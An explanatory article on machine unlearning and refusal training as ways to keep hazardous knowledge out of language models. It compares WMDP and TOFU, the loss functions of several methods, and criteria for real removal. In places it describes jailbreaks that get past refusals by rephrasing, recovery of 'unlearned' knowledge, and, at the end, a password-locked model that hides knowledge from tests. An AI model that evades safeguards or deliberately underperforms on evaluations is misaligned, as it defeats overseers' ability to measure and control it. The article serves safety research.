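# Refusal and "I don't know" training as baselines for hazardous-knowledge unlearning

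## What are unlearning and refusal training, and what do WMDP and TOFU test?

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained AI model lose part of what it learned, without retraining it from scratch. One of its main purposes in language models, the systems behind chatbots, is safety. A developer may want a model that can help a biology student but not somebody planning a biological weapon. The usual method is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous questions. Advocates of unlearning want to go further and remove the knowledge the model would need to answer them. Researchers disagree about whether current methods do this or only produce another kind of refusal, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure the difference.

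### How a model learns facts, and how it learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text. At each step, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. Predicting text well requires some grasp of what the text is about, so the model picks up facts along the way. These facts are spread across the weights, which is a large part of why removing one is hard.

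The second stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it mostly to shape behaviour, for instance to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions, but it can also add new facts.

Some pretraining text is dangerous. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out that it is nearly impossible to remove all of it beforehand from trillions of tokens of internet data. Developers therefore add refusal training, which fine-tunes the model to politely decline hazardous requests. For example, a model asked for help with a weapon replies that it cannot assist.

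A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks have become harder to find, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. If rewording a request produces a detailed and correct answer, the answer must have been in the model all along, and refusal training had changed when the model gives it.

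### What unlearning promises

Interest in unlearning began with privacy. A person who has the right to make a company delete their data may reasonably want it removed from the company's model too. Researchers later applied unlearning to hazardous knowledge. Both uses involve a forget set, which holds the texts or questions whose content the model should no longer know, and a retain set, which holds those on which it should perform as well as before. Training pushes the model away from its old behaviour on the forget set and keeps its behaviour steady on the retain set. Without the retain set, training could remove the model's knowledge of virology by damaging all its abilities.

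Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They described refusal training as the main safeguard at the time and noted that adversaries could bypass it. They also considered filtering the pretraining data, but objected that later fine-tuning can reintroduce the filtered material. They argued that unlearning is safer because "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge" that a malicious user needs.

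Li and colleagues intended unlearning for companies that keep their model's weights private and apply it just before serving the model to customers. For models whose weights anyone can download, they expected unlearning to stop misuse of the model as released, but they set aside cases where someone trains the knowledge back in. In a small supporting trial, they took one biology question and one cybersecurity question that the original Yi-34B, an open chat model, refused to answer, and ran an automated search for text that would break the refusal. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. This result is encouraging, but the trial covered only two questions and one kind of attack.

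### WMDP

Most of the evidence on unlearning comes from two benchmarks, WMDP and TOFU, which are public tests for comparing methods. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes both as widely used, and *ICCU* (2026) also relies on them.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A public list of questions about how to build weapons would itself be a hazard, so the writers aimed for a proxy, knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous material or leads up to it. They also removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive.

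Li and colleagues checked whether the public WMDP questions are a fair proxy for more dangerous knowledge, using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model with about 7 billion weights, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The public questions therefore seem to be a reasonably good proxy, at least for that model and unlearning method.

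The size of the benchmark differs from paper to paper. An early version had 4,157 questions. According to a note of 23 April 2024 on the project's code page, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers dropped some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. The version of *The WMDP Benchmark* published at the machine-learning conference ICML has 3,668 questions, as does the ready-made test in Inspect Evals' *WMDP*. "WMDP" below means this released set, which has 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

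The forget set contains documents, not the test questions. For biology, these are papers from PubMed, the index of biomedical research, including papers that the question writers had used. For cybersecurity, they are passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, which Li and colleagues found by keyword and then filtered with a language model. The idea is that a useful method should remove knowledge of a whole field using a sample of its literature, without access to the questions. For the retain set, Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also assembled texts on general biology and computing, but their method worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, because training on related material risked restoring the forgotten knowledge.

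Chemistry has only a small role here. Li and colleagues were unsure that unlearning it justified the loss of general ability, so they used the chemistry questions only for measurement. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* leaves chemistry out because the chemistry forget texts are not public.

The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly, and random guessing gets about 25%. Zephyr-7B starts at 63.7% in biology and 44.0% in cybersecurity, so unlearning can lower its score by almost 39 points in biology but only 19 in cybersecurity before reaching the guessing level. Łucki and colleagues focus on the biology questions because this smaller gap makes the cybersecurity results vary more.

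A low WMDP score is only useful if the model keeps its other abilities, so researchers also report a measure of general ability. This is usually accuracy on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to chemistry. Much of this research uses models far weaker than the ones people worry about. Zephyr-7B, for example, scores 58.1% on MMLU, while leading models score over 90%.

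An average over MMLU's 57 subjects can also hide a large drop in one of them. RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by only one point, but the model's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. Those questions test introductory knowledge that RMU was meant to preserve.

### TOFU

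*TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) was motivated by privacy, particularly the case of a person who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget it. The benchmark uses 200 fictitious authors instead of real people. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each author, 4,000 in all.

One of them is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. His father, in the invented biography, was a florist, and his mother a game developer.

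In the first batch of 50 authors that GPT-4 invented for TOFU, most were born in the 1970s, with a heavy concentration in 1975, and the book titles often used words like "echoes" and "whispers". This was a problem because a model could guess such details from patterns it learned in pretraining. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a database of real books.

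A researcher who uses TOFU first fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, this raised the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researcher then tries to make the model unlearn a forget set of 1, 5 or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people). The remaining authors form the retain set. Questions about real writers and general world facts measure how much unlearning damages other knowledge. In one run on the 5% forget set, Maini and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply on the retained authors as well as the forgotten ones. It dropped less on real writers and hardly changed on world facts.

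Invented authors are useful because their facts have only one source. Basil appears in no model's pretraining data, so anything a model has learned about his parents comes from those 20 pairs. A researcher can fine-tune the original model on every author except those in the forget set, such as Basil, to get a model that was never trained on their facts. This model, called the retrained reference, takes little compute to make because it needs only one more round of fine-tuning. Unlearning should produce a model that behaves like the retrained reference, and TOFU's main forgetting score is a statistical comparison between the two.

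*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) shows how two such models answer a question about Basil's parents. The model trained on all the authors correctly answers that they are a florist and a game developer. The retrained reference answers fluently but wrongly that his father was a well-respected doctor and his mother a distinguished military officer.

WMDP has no reference model trained without the hazardous knowledge. To make one, somebody would have to find every text containing that knowledge in a corpus of trillions of tokens, then repeat the pretraining without those texts. Shkabrii and colleagues, like most people in the field, instead use 25%, the score expected from random guessing, as the target. This is convenient, but WMDP doesn't establish that a model that never trained on the dangerous papers would score exactly 25%. General biology might be enough to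 rule out some of the options.

So TOFU measures unlearning better, but WMDP's material is more relevant. A few rounds of fine-tuning teach the model about Basil, and almost nothing else in the model depends on those facts. Knowledge of viruses comes from thousands of documents and overlaps with ordinary medicine, so a method that works on Basil may well fail on viruses. "I don't know" (IDK) training is also easier to set up on TOFU, because the forget set already consists of questions and a researcher can replace each answer with "I don't know" and fine-tune on the result. WMDP's documents contain no questions, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) leaves IDK training out of its WMDP comparison for this reason. This obstacle is minor, since questions can be generated from the documents, as Łucki and colleagues did with GPT-4.

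### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a simple or familiar method that researchers run alongside a new one to find out how much of the result requires the new method. For unlearning, the obvious choice is a refusal baseline, which is a copy of the same model fine-tuned to decline questions on the forget topic.

Suppose one copy of a model is trained to unlearn Basil, and another is fine-tuned to reply "I don't know" whenever he comes up. Neither copy mentions the florist when asked about his parents, but the second copy's training gave it no particular reason to lose the fact. If the two copies get the same score, the score isn't evidence that unlearning removed the fact from the first copy, although it may have.

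The same worry applies to WMDP. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. This is a fair inference for an unaltered model, since little else would explain a low score, but it is weaker when developers have trained the model specifically to lower its score. The way WMDP is usually scored offers some protection. Evaluators ignore what the model would write in conversation and count whichever of the letters A to D it makes most probable, so even a model that would refuse gets a score. They would have to run the baseline to find out whether refusal training leaves that score unchanged or lowers it.

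Maini and colleagues included IDK training in TOFU from the start. Li and colleagues argued that unlearning is better than refusal training, but they compared RMU with three other unlearning methods and not with a model fine-tuned to refuse questions on the WMDP topics. They did note that an unlearned model might keep the knowledge and refuse to answer, and they examined RMU's internal activations for traces of that knowledge. Łucki and colleagues later trained a refusal model from Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues had also used.

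## How does each method change the model?

Unlearning and refusal training are both kinds of fine-tuning. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that lowers a number called the loss, and the methods differ in what goes into that number. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give a general form:

$$\text{loss} = \text{forget loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{retain loss}$$

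The forget loss depends on the model's behavior on the forget set, and the retain loss depends on its behavior on the retain set. The researcher chooses the number λ to balance the two losses.

Fan and colleagues sort twelve methods into three families by forget loss. Divergence-driven methods, such as gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's. Representation-based methods, such as RMU, disrupt the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Rejection-based methods, such as IDK training, teach the model to reply with a refusal. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler division between targeted methods, which specify what the model should reply instead, and untargeted methods, which don't.

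Let x be the question about Basil's parents, and let y be the true answer, a florist and a game developer. A model with weights θ gives this answer the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. This product can be very small, so the formulas use its logarithm. The log-probability is 0 for an answer the model is certain to give, and more negative for less likely answers. A fall of 10 makes an answer about 22,000 times less likely.

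$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability in the original model, a copy frozen just before unlearning. Papers often call this copy the "reference model", but it is different from the retrained reference, which was never trained on Basil. $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which makes the correct answer more likely. Gradient ascent flips the sign and lowers this instead:

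$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The reasoning is that fine-tuning on Basil's question-answer pairs lowered the loss on them, so raising the loss again should roughly undo what the model learned. Every step makes the florist answer less likely, but the formula doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

Gradient difference adds a retain loss, which is just ordinary fine-tuning on the retained authors:

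$$L_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_R\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Maini and colleagues also tried a version called KL minimization. Its retain loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to penalise changes to the model's next-token predictions on the retained authors. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Most of the later methods can use either retain loss.

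Gradient ascent tends to wreck the model, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their TOFU runs, the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its output turned into gibberish. The forgetting score, which measures how closely the model resembles the retrained reference, improved briefly and then collapsed too. When the model was trained to forget two authors, the score peaked at the sixth training step. Stopping early would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in when to stop.

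The retain loss doesn't reliably prevent this. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model trained with gradient difference to forget ten authors. When asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, it correctly answered Paris, France, and then wrote "work" over and over.

Gradient ascent collapses because its push on the model grows as the correct answer becomes less likely. In a model that picks one answer from a fixed list and gives the correct one probability p, ordinary training raises the correct answer's score with a push proportional to 1 − p. When p reaches 0.98, the push is down to 0.02, so training settles down once the model has learned the answer. Gradient ascent lowers the score with a push of the same size, which starts at 0.02, reaches 0.99 when p has fallen to 0.01, and stays near 1 from then on.

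The training pushes hardest on facts that the model has already stopped producing. It also has no natural end point, since a probability can always get closer to zero and its logarithm can fall forever. The model uses the same weights for its other knowledge and its grammar, so continued training damages those as well. Adding a retain loss doesn't fix this, because that loss can't fall below zero, while the forget term can fall without limit and outweigh it.

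This also explains why the forgetting score gets worse again. The retrained reference gives the florist answer a modest probability, as it would any other plausible pair of jobs. Gradient ascent lowers the model's probability for that answer to that level and then below it.

### NPO

NPO is an attempt to keep gradient ascent's push but weaken it once the answer has become unlikely. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers normally use to train a model on pairs of replies where people preferred one to the other. Call the preferred reply $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). For each reply, let R be the change in its log-probability since training began:

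$$R_w = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad R_l = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Both start at 0. If the rejected reply's log-probability falls by 10, then $R_l$ is −10. The DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta R_w - \beta R_l\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains on the rejected one. The positive number β sets how soon the loss levels off as the lead grows, with a larger β making it level off sooner.

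A forget set fits half of this scheme. It supplies a reply to reject, the florist answer, but no reply to prefer. Zhang and colleagues therefore deleted the $R_w$ term. They also doubled what was left, which makes the push start at the same strength as in gradient ascent:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta R\right)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\beta R}\right)\right]$$

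Here R is the change in the log-probability of the true answer. As the answer becomes very unlikely, $e^{\beta R}$ and the loss both approach 0, whereas the gradient ascent loss goes to minus infinity.

The gradients make the comparison clearer. Write $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the answer more likely. Both methods move the weights the opposite way:

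$$\nabla L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right], \qquad \nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[W\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta} = 2\sigma(\beta R)$$

NPO differs from gradient ascent only in the weight W. With β = 0.1, a common setting, R starts at 0 and W at 1, so NPO initially pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. When the log-probability of the florist answer has fallen by 10, W is about 0.54. When it has fallen by 50, W is about 0.013 and NPO has nearly stopped lowering that answer's probability. The fall of 50 is spread over the whole sentence. Over 25 tokens it averages 2 per token, which makes each token about seven times less likely on average.

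NPO turns into gradient ascent as β goes to 0. In the formula for W, βR goes to 0 whatever R is, so W goes to 1 and never shrinks. The losses also match, up to constants. For small β, $\log(1+e^{\beta R})$ is approximately $\log 2 + \beta R/2$, so the NPO loss for one example is approximately $(2/\beta)\log 2 + R$. The first term doesn't depend on the weights, and R differs from the gradient ascent loss only by the original model's log-probability, which is also fixed.

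Zhang and colleagues proved how much difference W makes in a simple two-class logistic model. If the forget examples overlap little with one another, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, while NPO moves it in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 therefore takes gradient ascent 100 times as far but NPO only about twice as far. NPO never stops moving the model, so it slows the collapse but doesn't rule it out.

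Language models differ greatly from this simple case. Zhang and colleagues also trained theirs with AdamW, a standard training algorithm that largely evens out the size of the steps, so a small W doesn't by itself mean a small step. In practice, W probably matters most relative to the retain loss, which accounts for more of each step as W shrinks.

A model trained with NPO and a retain loss typically gives fluent but wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues asked one for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date in 1956. It named a Fatima Al-Sabah, but the author's name is Basil. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves how answers about authors usually read, while the NPO term removes the specific facts.

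NPO is less stable on a broad subject. When Łucki and colleagues first applied it to WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material without a retain loss, the models quickly diverged and lost their general abilities. They added a retain loss and chose β = 0.05. This value makes NPO closer to gradient ascent, because W is still about 0.15 after the log-probability falls by 50.

### RMU

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's activations and ignores its answers. Its loss is

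$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\left\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\left\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the model reads token t, and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same list in the original model. L is the number of tokens in the text, and the double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance. The vector **u** is a random direction of length 1, which the researcher draws once before training and keeps fixed. The number c sets how far along that direction the target lies, and α is the weight of the retain term.

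The first term is smallest when every token of every forget text produces the same activations, c**u**, which then carry no information about what the text says. The second term keeps the activations on retain texts close to their original values. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a definite target, so its loss can't decrease indefinitely.

Li and colleagues change only a small part of the model. They measure the activations at one fairly early layer and train only that layer and the two before it. These are layers 5 to 7 of 32 in Zephyr-7B. Within them, they adjust only the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the part of each layer where they assume knowledge is stored. They set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200 for this model. For the larger Yi-34B, they measure activations at layer 15 and set c to 300 and α to 350, so the settings vary a lot between models.

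According to Li and colleagues, RMU works because unusually large activations in an early layer are hard for later layers to process. In Yi-34B, the activations on hazardous biology texts rose sharply after about 200 training steps. They stayed close to their original size on general biology texts, which the training didn't use.

RMU's forerunner was CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). The two are easy to confuse because one version of the WMDP paper names CUT in its abstract but describes RMU in the body. CUT steered activations away from an "expert" direction and towards a "novice" one, to make the model process dangerous material as a beginner would. Further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered and that the benefit came from making the activations larger. Li and colleagues then replaced the novice direction with a random one and got the same performance.

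If a researcher applied RMU to texts about Basil, a question about his parents would produce activations near c**u** at the chosen layer, leaving the later layers with little usable information. But the loss contains no term for the florist answer or any other answer. Łucki and colleagues describe the trained model as behaving much like a switch that is very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears, the activations become distorted for every token that follows. On this description, RMU teaches a few layers to recognise a topic and block further processing of it, which may not be the same as deleting the facts. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, writing that because they change only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

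### IDK training

IDK training is the simplest of the methods. Maini and colleagues used 100 versions of the "I don't know" reply, and the loss is the usual one for fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{IDK}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_R\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the "I don't know" reply. The second term is the same retain loss as in gradient difference. Both terms are ordinary training losses that can't fall below zero, so nothing drives the model to diverge.

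The florist answer doesn't appear in the forget term, but it still loses some probability because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1. If the model comes to reply "I don't know" 99% of the time, the florist answer can have at most a 1% chance. This is a log-probability of about −4.6, a small drop compared with the drop of 50 in the NPO example.

Much of that fall may come from the first word. IDK training makes the reply more likely to begin with "I" and less likely to begin with the first word of the true answer. The training examples then cover only how to continue after "I", not what should follow "Basil's father was a", so they don't directly train the model to make "florist" less likely at that point. It could still become less likely as a side effect, since all the model's predictions share the same weights.

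More visibly, the model also starts refusing questions it should answer. Retain questions about other invented authors look much like forget questions. Zhang and colleagues found that IDK-trained models sometimes responded "I don't know" even to commonsense questions.

### DPO with refusals

A researcher can also use the full DPO loss. For a question about Basil, the refusal is the preferred reply $y_w$ and the florist answer is the rejected reply $y_l$. Maini and colleagues tried this on TOFU but found it unstable and hard to optimise, so they settled on plain IDK training. Zhang and colleagues later ran it on TOFU with β = 0.1.

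Łucki and colleagues used DPO for their refusal baseline on WMDP, with 80 refusals written by GPT-4 as the preferred responses. For questions from the retain set, they trained the model to prefer the answer over the refusal.

The gradient of the DPO loss has one weight, w, which applies to both replies:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[w\left(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right], \qquad w = \sigma\left(-\beta(R_w - R_l)\right)$$

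Each training step makes the refusal more likely and the florist answer less likely. Before the refusal's probability changes, $R_w$ is 0 and w is $\sigma(\beta R_l)$. This is exactly half of NPO's weight, so DPO with refusals lowers the true answer's probability as NPO does, but half as strongly.

The difference appears once the refusal becomes more likely. With β = 0.1, w starts at 0.5. If the refusal's log-probability rises by 20 while the florist answer's stays the same, w falls to $\sigma(-2)$, or about 0.12, and the loss drops from 6.9 to 1.3. The push against the florist answer is then about a quarter as strong, although that answer is as likely as before. NPO's weight would still be 1.

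A rise of 20 is quite plausible. A model trained to answer questions about Basil might assign a particular refusal a log-probability of −21, or roughly one in a billion. A rise of 20 would bring this to −1, a probability of 37%. The florist answer may lose some probability as a result, but a drop from 90% to 60% is only 0.4 on the log scale.

The formula allows this outcome but doesn't guarantee it. Training never completely stops pushing down the florist answer, and once the refusal is almost certain, further training works mainly by making the florist answer less likely. How much less likely it becomes depends on β and on how long the researcher trains. For cybersecurity, Łucki and colleagues used β = 0.5, and at that setting a rise of 20 in the refusal's log-probability would reduce the weight on the push to about 0.00005.

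### IDK with answer preservation

Yuan and colleagues designed IDK+AP to stop IDK-trained models from refusing too much. It keeps the forget term of IDK training and changes the retain loss to one they call answer preservation:

$$L_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x)\right)\right]$$

This loss looks like DPO with the roles reversed, except that it compares the two replies directly, without involving the original model. For example, Yevgeny Grimkov, another of TOFU's invented authors, has published nine novels. When he is in the retain set, the model should still answer "nine" when asked how many. The loss falls when "nine" becomes more likely relative to "I don't know".

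Its gradient again has a weight, $\sigma(\beta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x))$. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.5 when the model is as likely to refuse as to answer, and below 0.01 when the answer's log-probability is 50 higher. Training therefore concentrates on retain questions that the model has begun to refuse. An ordinary retain loss raises the probability of the correct answer but has no term that lowers the probability of refusal.

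Fan and colleagues call IDK+AP similar in spirit to DPO. The comparison is fair for the retain questions but not for the forget questions, where the loss still contains only the "I don't know" reply. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) accordingly lists answer preservation as a retain loss, which researchers can combine with other forget losses.

### Two kinds of refusal baseline

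Fan and colleagues classify DPO and the IDK methods together as rejection-based, since all of them train the model to refuse. Classifying the methods by how they treat the true answer gives different groups.

| Method | Directly makes the true answer less likely? | Trains a specific reply instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO | Yes | No |
| RMU | No, it changes activations | No |
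| IDK training, IDK+AP | No | Yes |
| DPO with refusals | Yes | Yes |

"Refusal baseline" can therefore mean either plain IDK training or DPO. Both teach the model a reply, but only DPO also penalises the true answer, through an NPO-like term, so it is partly an unlearning method itself. The names make this difference easy to miss, because Maini and colleagues call their plain IDK training "preference optimization".

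The choice of method matters a great deal on WMDP, where the score depends on the probability the model gives the correct letter. Łucki and colleagues wrote their training questions in WMDP's format, with options A to D, and used the correct letter followed by its text as the rejected reply. This trained their refusal baseline to lower the probability of the correct letter. Plain IDK training on the same questions would have had no loss term that does this.

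If a DPO baseline scores the same as NPO, it may be because both make the true answer less likely. The same score from a plain IDK model would be stronger evidence that the test can't distinguish unlearning from refusal, because plain IDK training never penalises the true answer.

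## What would make unlearning different in kind from refusal?

Different training losses can produce the same kind of result. A model trained with gradient ascent might keep a fact in its weights and just stop stating it, as a model trained to refuse presumably does. To show that unlearning differs in kind from refusal, researchers need a criterion that an unlearned model can meet and a refusal-trained model can't. They have proposed several, but the same model sometimes meets one and fails another.

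Removal takes the knowledge out of the weights, so only teaching it again can restore it. Suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights but keeps it out of ordinary answers. Obfuscation is a kind of suppression in which the model gives garbled, wrong or irrelevant answers even though it still has the knowledge. Researchers use "obfuscation" loosely, and Łucki and colleagues apply it to almost any hiding of knowledge.

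Removing knowledge is also different from removing data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can delete a phone number from the training data and train a new model that still produces the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

### Matching a model that never saw the data

The oldest criterion is retraining equivalence, under which an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that only this deserves the name "machine unlearning". Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the definition compares the whole range of models that each procedure could produce. Unlearning is exact if, for every choice of D and F,

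$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})$$

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_{D\setminus F}$ is a model trained on everything except F, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over possible models. Hardly any method for large models can meet this, so there is also an approximate version:

$$\text{Dist}\left(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\right) \le \tau$$

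The researcher chooses the distance, Dist, and the tolerance, τ. The distance can compare the models' weights or their behaviour. One common choice requires the probability of every outcome to agree within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If retrained models give the florist answer about Basil's father 1% of the time, unlearned models must give it between about 0.9% and 1.1% of the time.

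IDK training clearly fails this test on TOFU, because the retrained reference makes up jobs for Basil's parents instead of answering "I don't know." RMU also fails, because it outputs gibberish. NPO with a retain loss comes closest, because its wrong answers are fluent. But a distance computed only from answers to the 20 questions about Basil could be small even if the florist fact were still in the weights. Yoon and colleagues therefore want researchers to run recovery tests too, and to compare the results with the retrained model's.

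Yoon and colleagues sort the other methods called unlearning by aim. Gradient ascent and NPO count as suppression because they lower the probability of chosen outputs. RMU counts as obfuscation, IDK training and DPO as refusal, and training a model on a replacement fact as editing. They consider all of these useful but want each to have its own name and baseline. Otherwise researchers can claim deletion when they have shown only that the model stopped answering. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on such a test, though the retrained model might get some of the questions partly right.

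They also give an example in which the model's answers would not show whether it had unlearned the material. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model could refuse every problem in that collection and still be better at mathematics from having trained on the solutions. Under retraining equivalence, it would have to lose whatever improvement came from them.

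This standard makes sense for deleting a person's records, but it fits hazardous knowledge poorly. If two papers report the same dangerous finding and only one is in the forget set, the retrained model may still reproduce the finding because it was trained on the other paper. An unlearned model that can also reproduce it would then meet the standard but still be unsafe.

Hazardous knowledge has no exact forget set. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting how to make a bomb should cover only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. The answer depends on what the developer wants to prevent, so it can't be determined from the training data. If the developer removes too little, the model can still work out the rest, but removing too much also removes ordinary science. Bogen and colleagues call such boundaries difficult to draw, if not arbitrary.

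For WMDP, this means that more computing power alone wouldn't settle which retrained model to use as the reference. A laboratory with unlimited computing power could train one model without the papers in the WMDP forget set, another without any virology, and a third without anything a biologist flagged. Each would be an exact reference for a different forget set, and the benchmark gives no reason to prefer one. Developers who train models on filtered data have to make the same choice when they design the filter.

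Yoon and colleagues reply that a researcher without an exact reference should name the best available substitute, such as the model before it saw the material, or claim only that the model no longer discloses the material. This is reasonable advice about terminology, but a developer can't use it to determine whether RMU offers any protection that refusal training lacks.

### Making the knowledge impossible to recover

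Łucki and colleagues use a criterion that needs no retrained model. They say unlearning fails if at least one method recovers significant accuracy without supplying the knowledge. The method may leave the weights unchanged or train the model further on data with little or no information about the answers. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) uses a stricter criterion, under which nobody should be able to recover the information by fine-tuning, probing the activations or any other strategy. No capable model can meet this criterion if it is taken literally, because fine-tuning on the forgotten documents can teach the model their content even if it never saw them before.

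Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the idea precise. Imagine that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and not in 1948. The original model would have learned a different year and would have slightly different weights. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights afterwards should show no predictable trace of which year was correct. In symbols,

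$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If both years were equally likely to begin with, weights that settle the question carry 1 bit of information about it. Weights that allow a correct guess 60% of the time carry about 0.03 bits. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

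Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by training the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the others. One of their datasets consists of randomly generated birth years for invented people. Learning four fifths of the years doesn't help the model guess the remaining fifth, so if it now gets those right, it must have kept them. Deeb and Roger prefer this to measuring how quickly a model relearns a forgotten fact, because relearning speed has no obvious baseline. A fact that returns after 50 training steps may have been hidden, or it may just be easy to learn.

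A single successful recovery shows that the knowledge survived, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it was removed, because the tester may not have found the right method. For example, a model trained to give its old answers only after a password would seem to have lost the knowledge in every test that left the password out.

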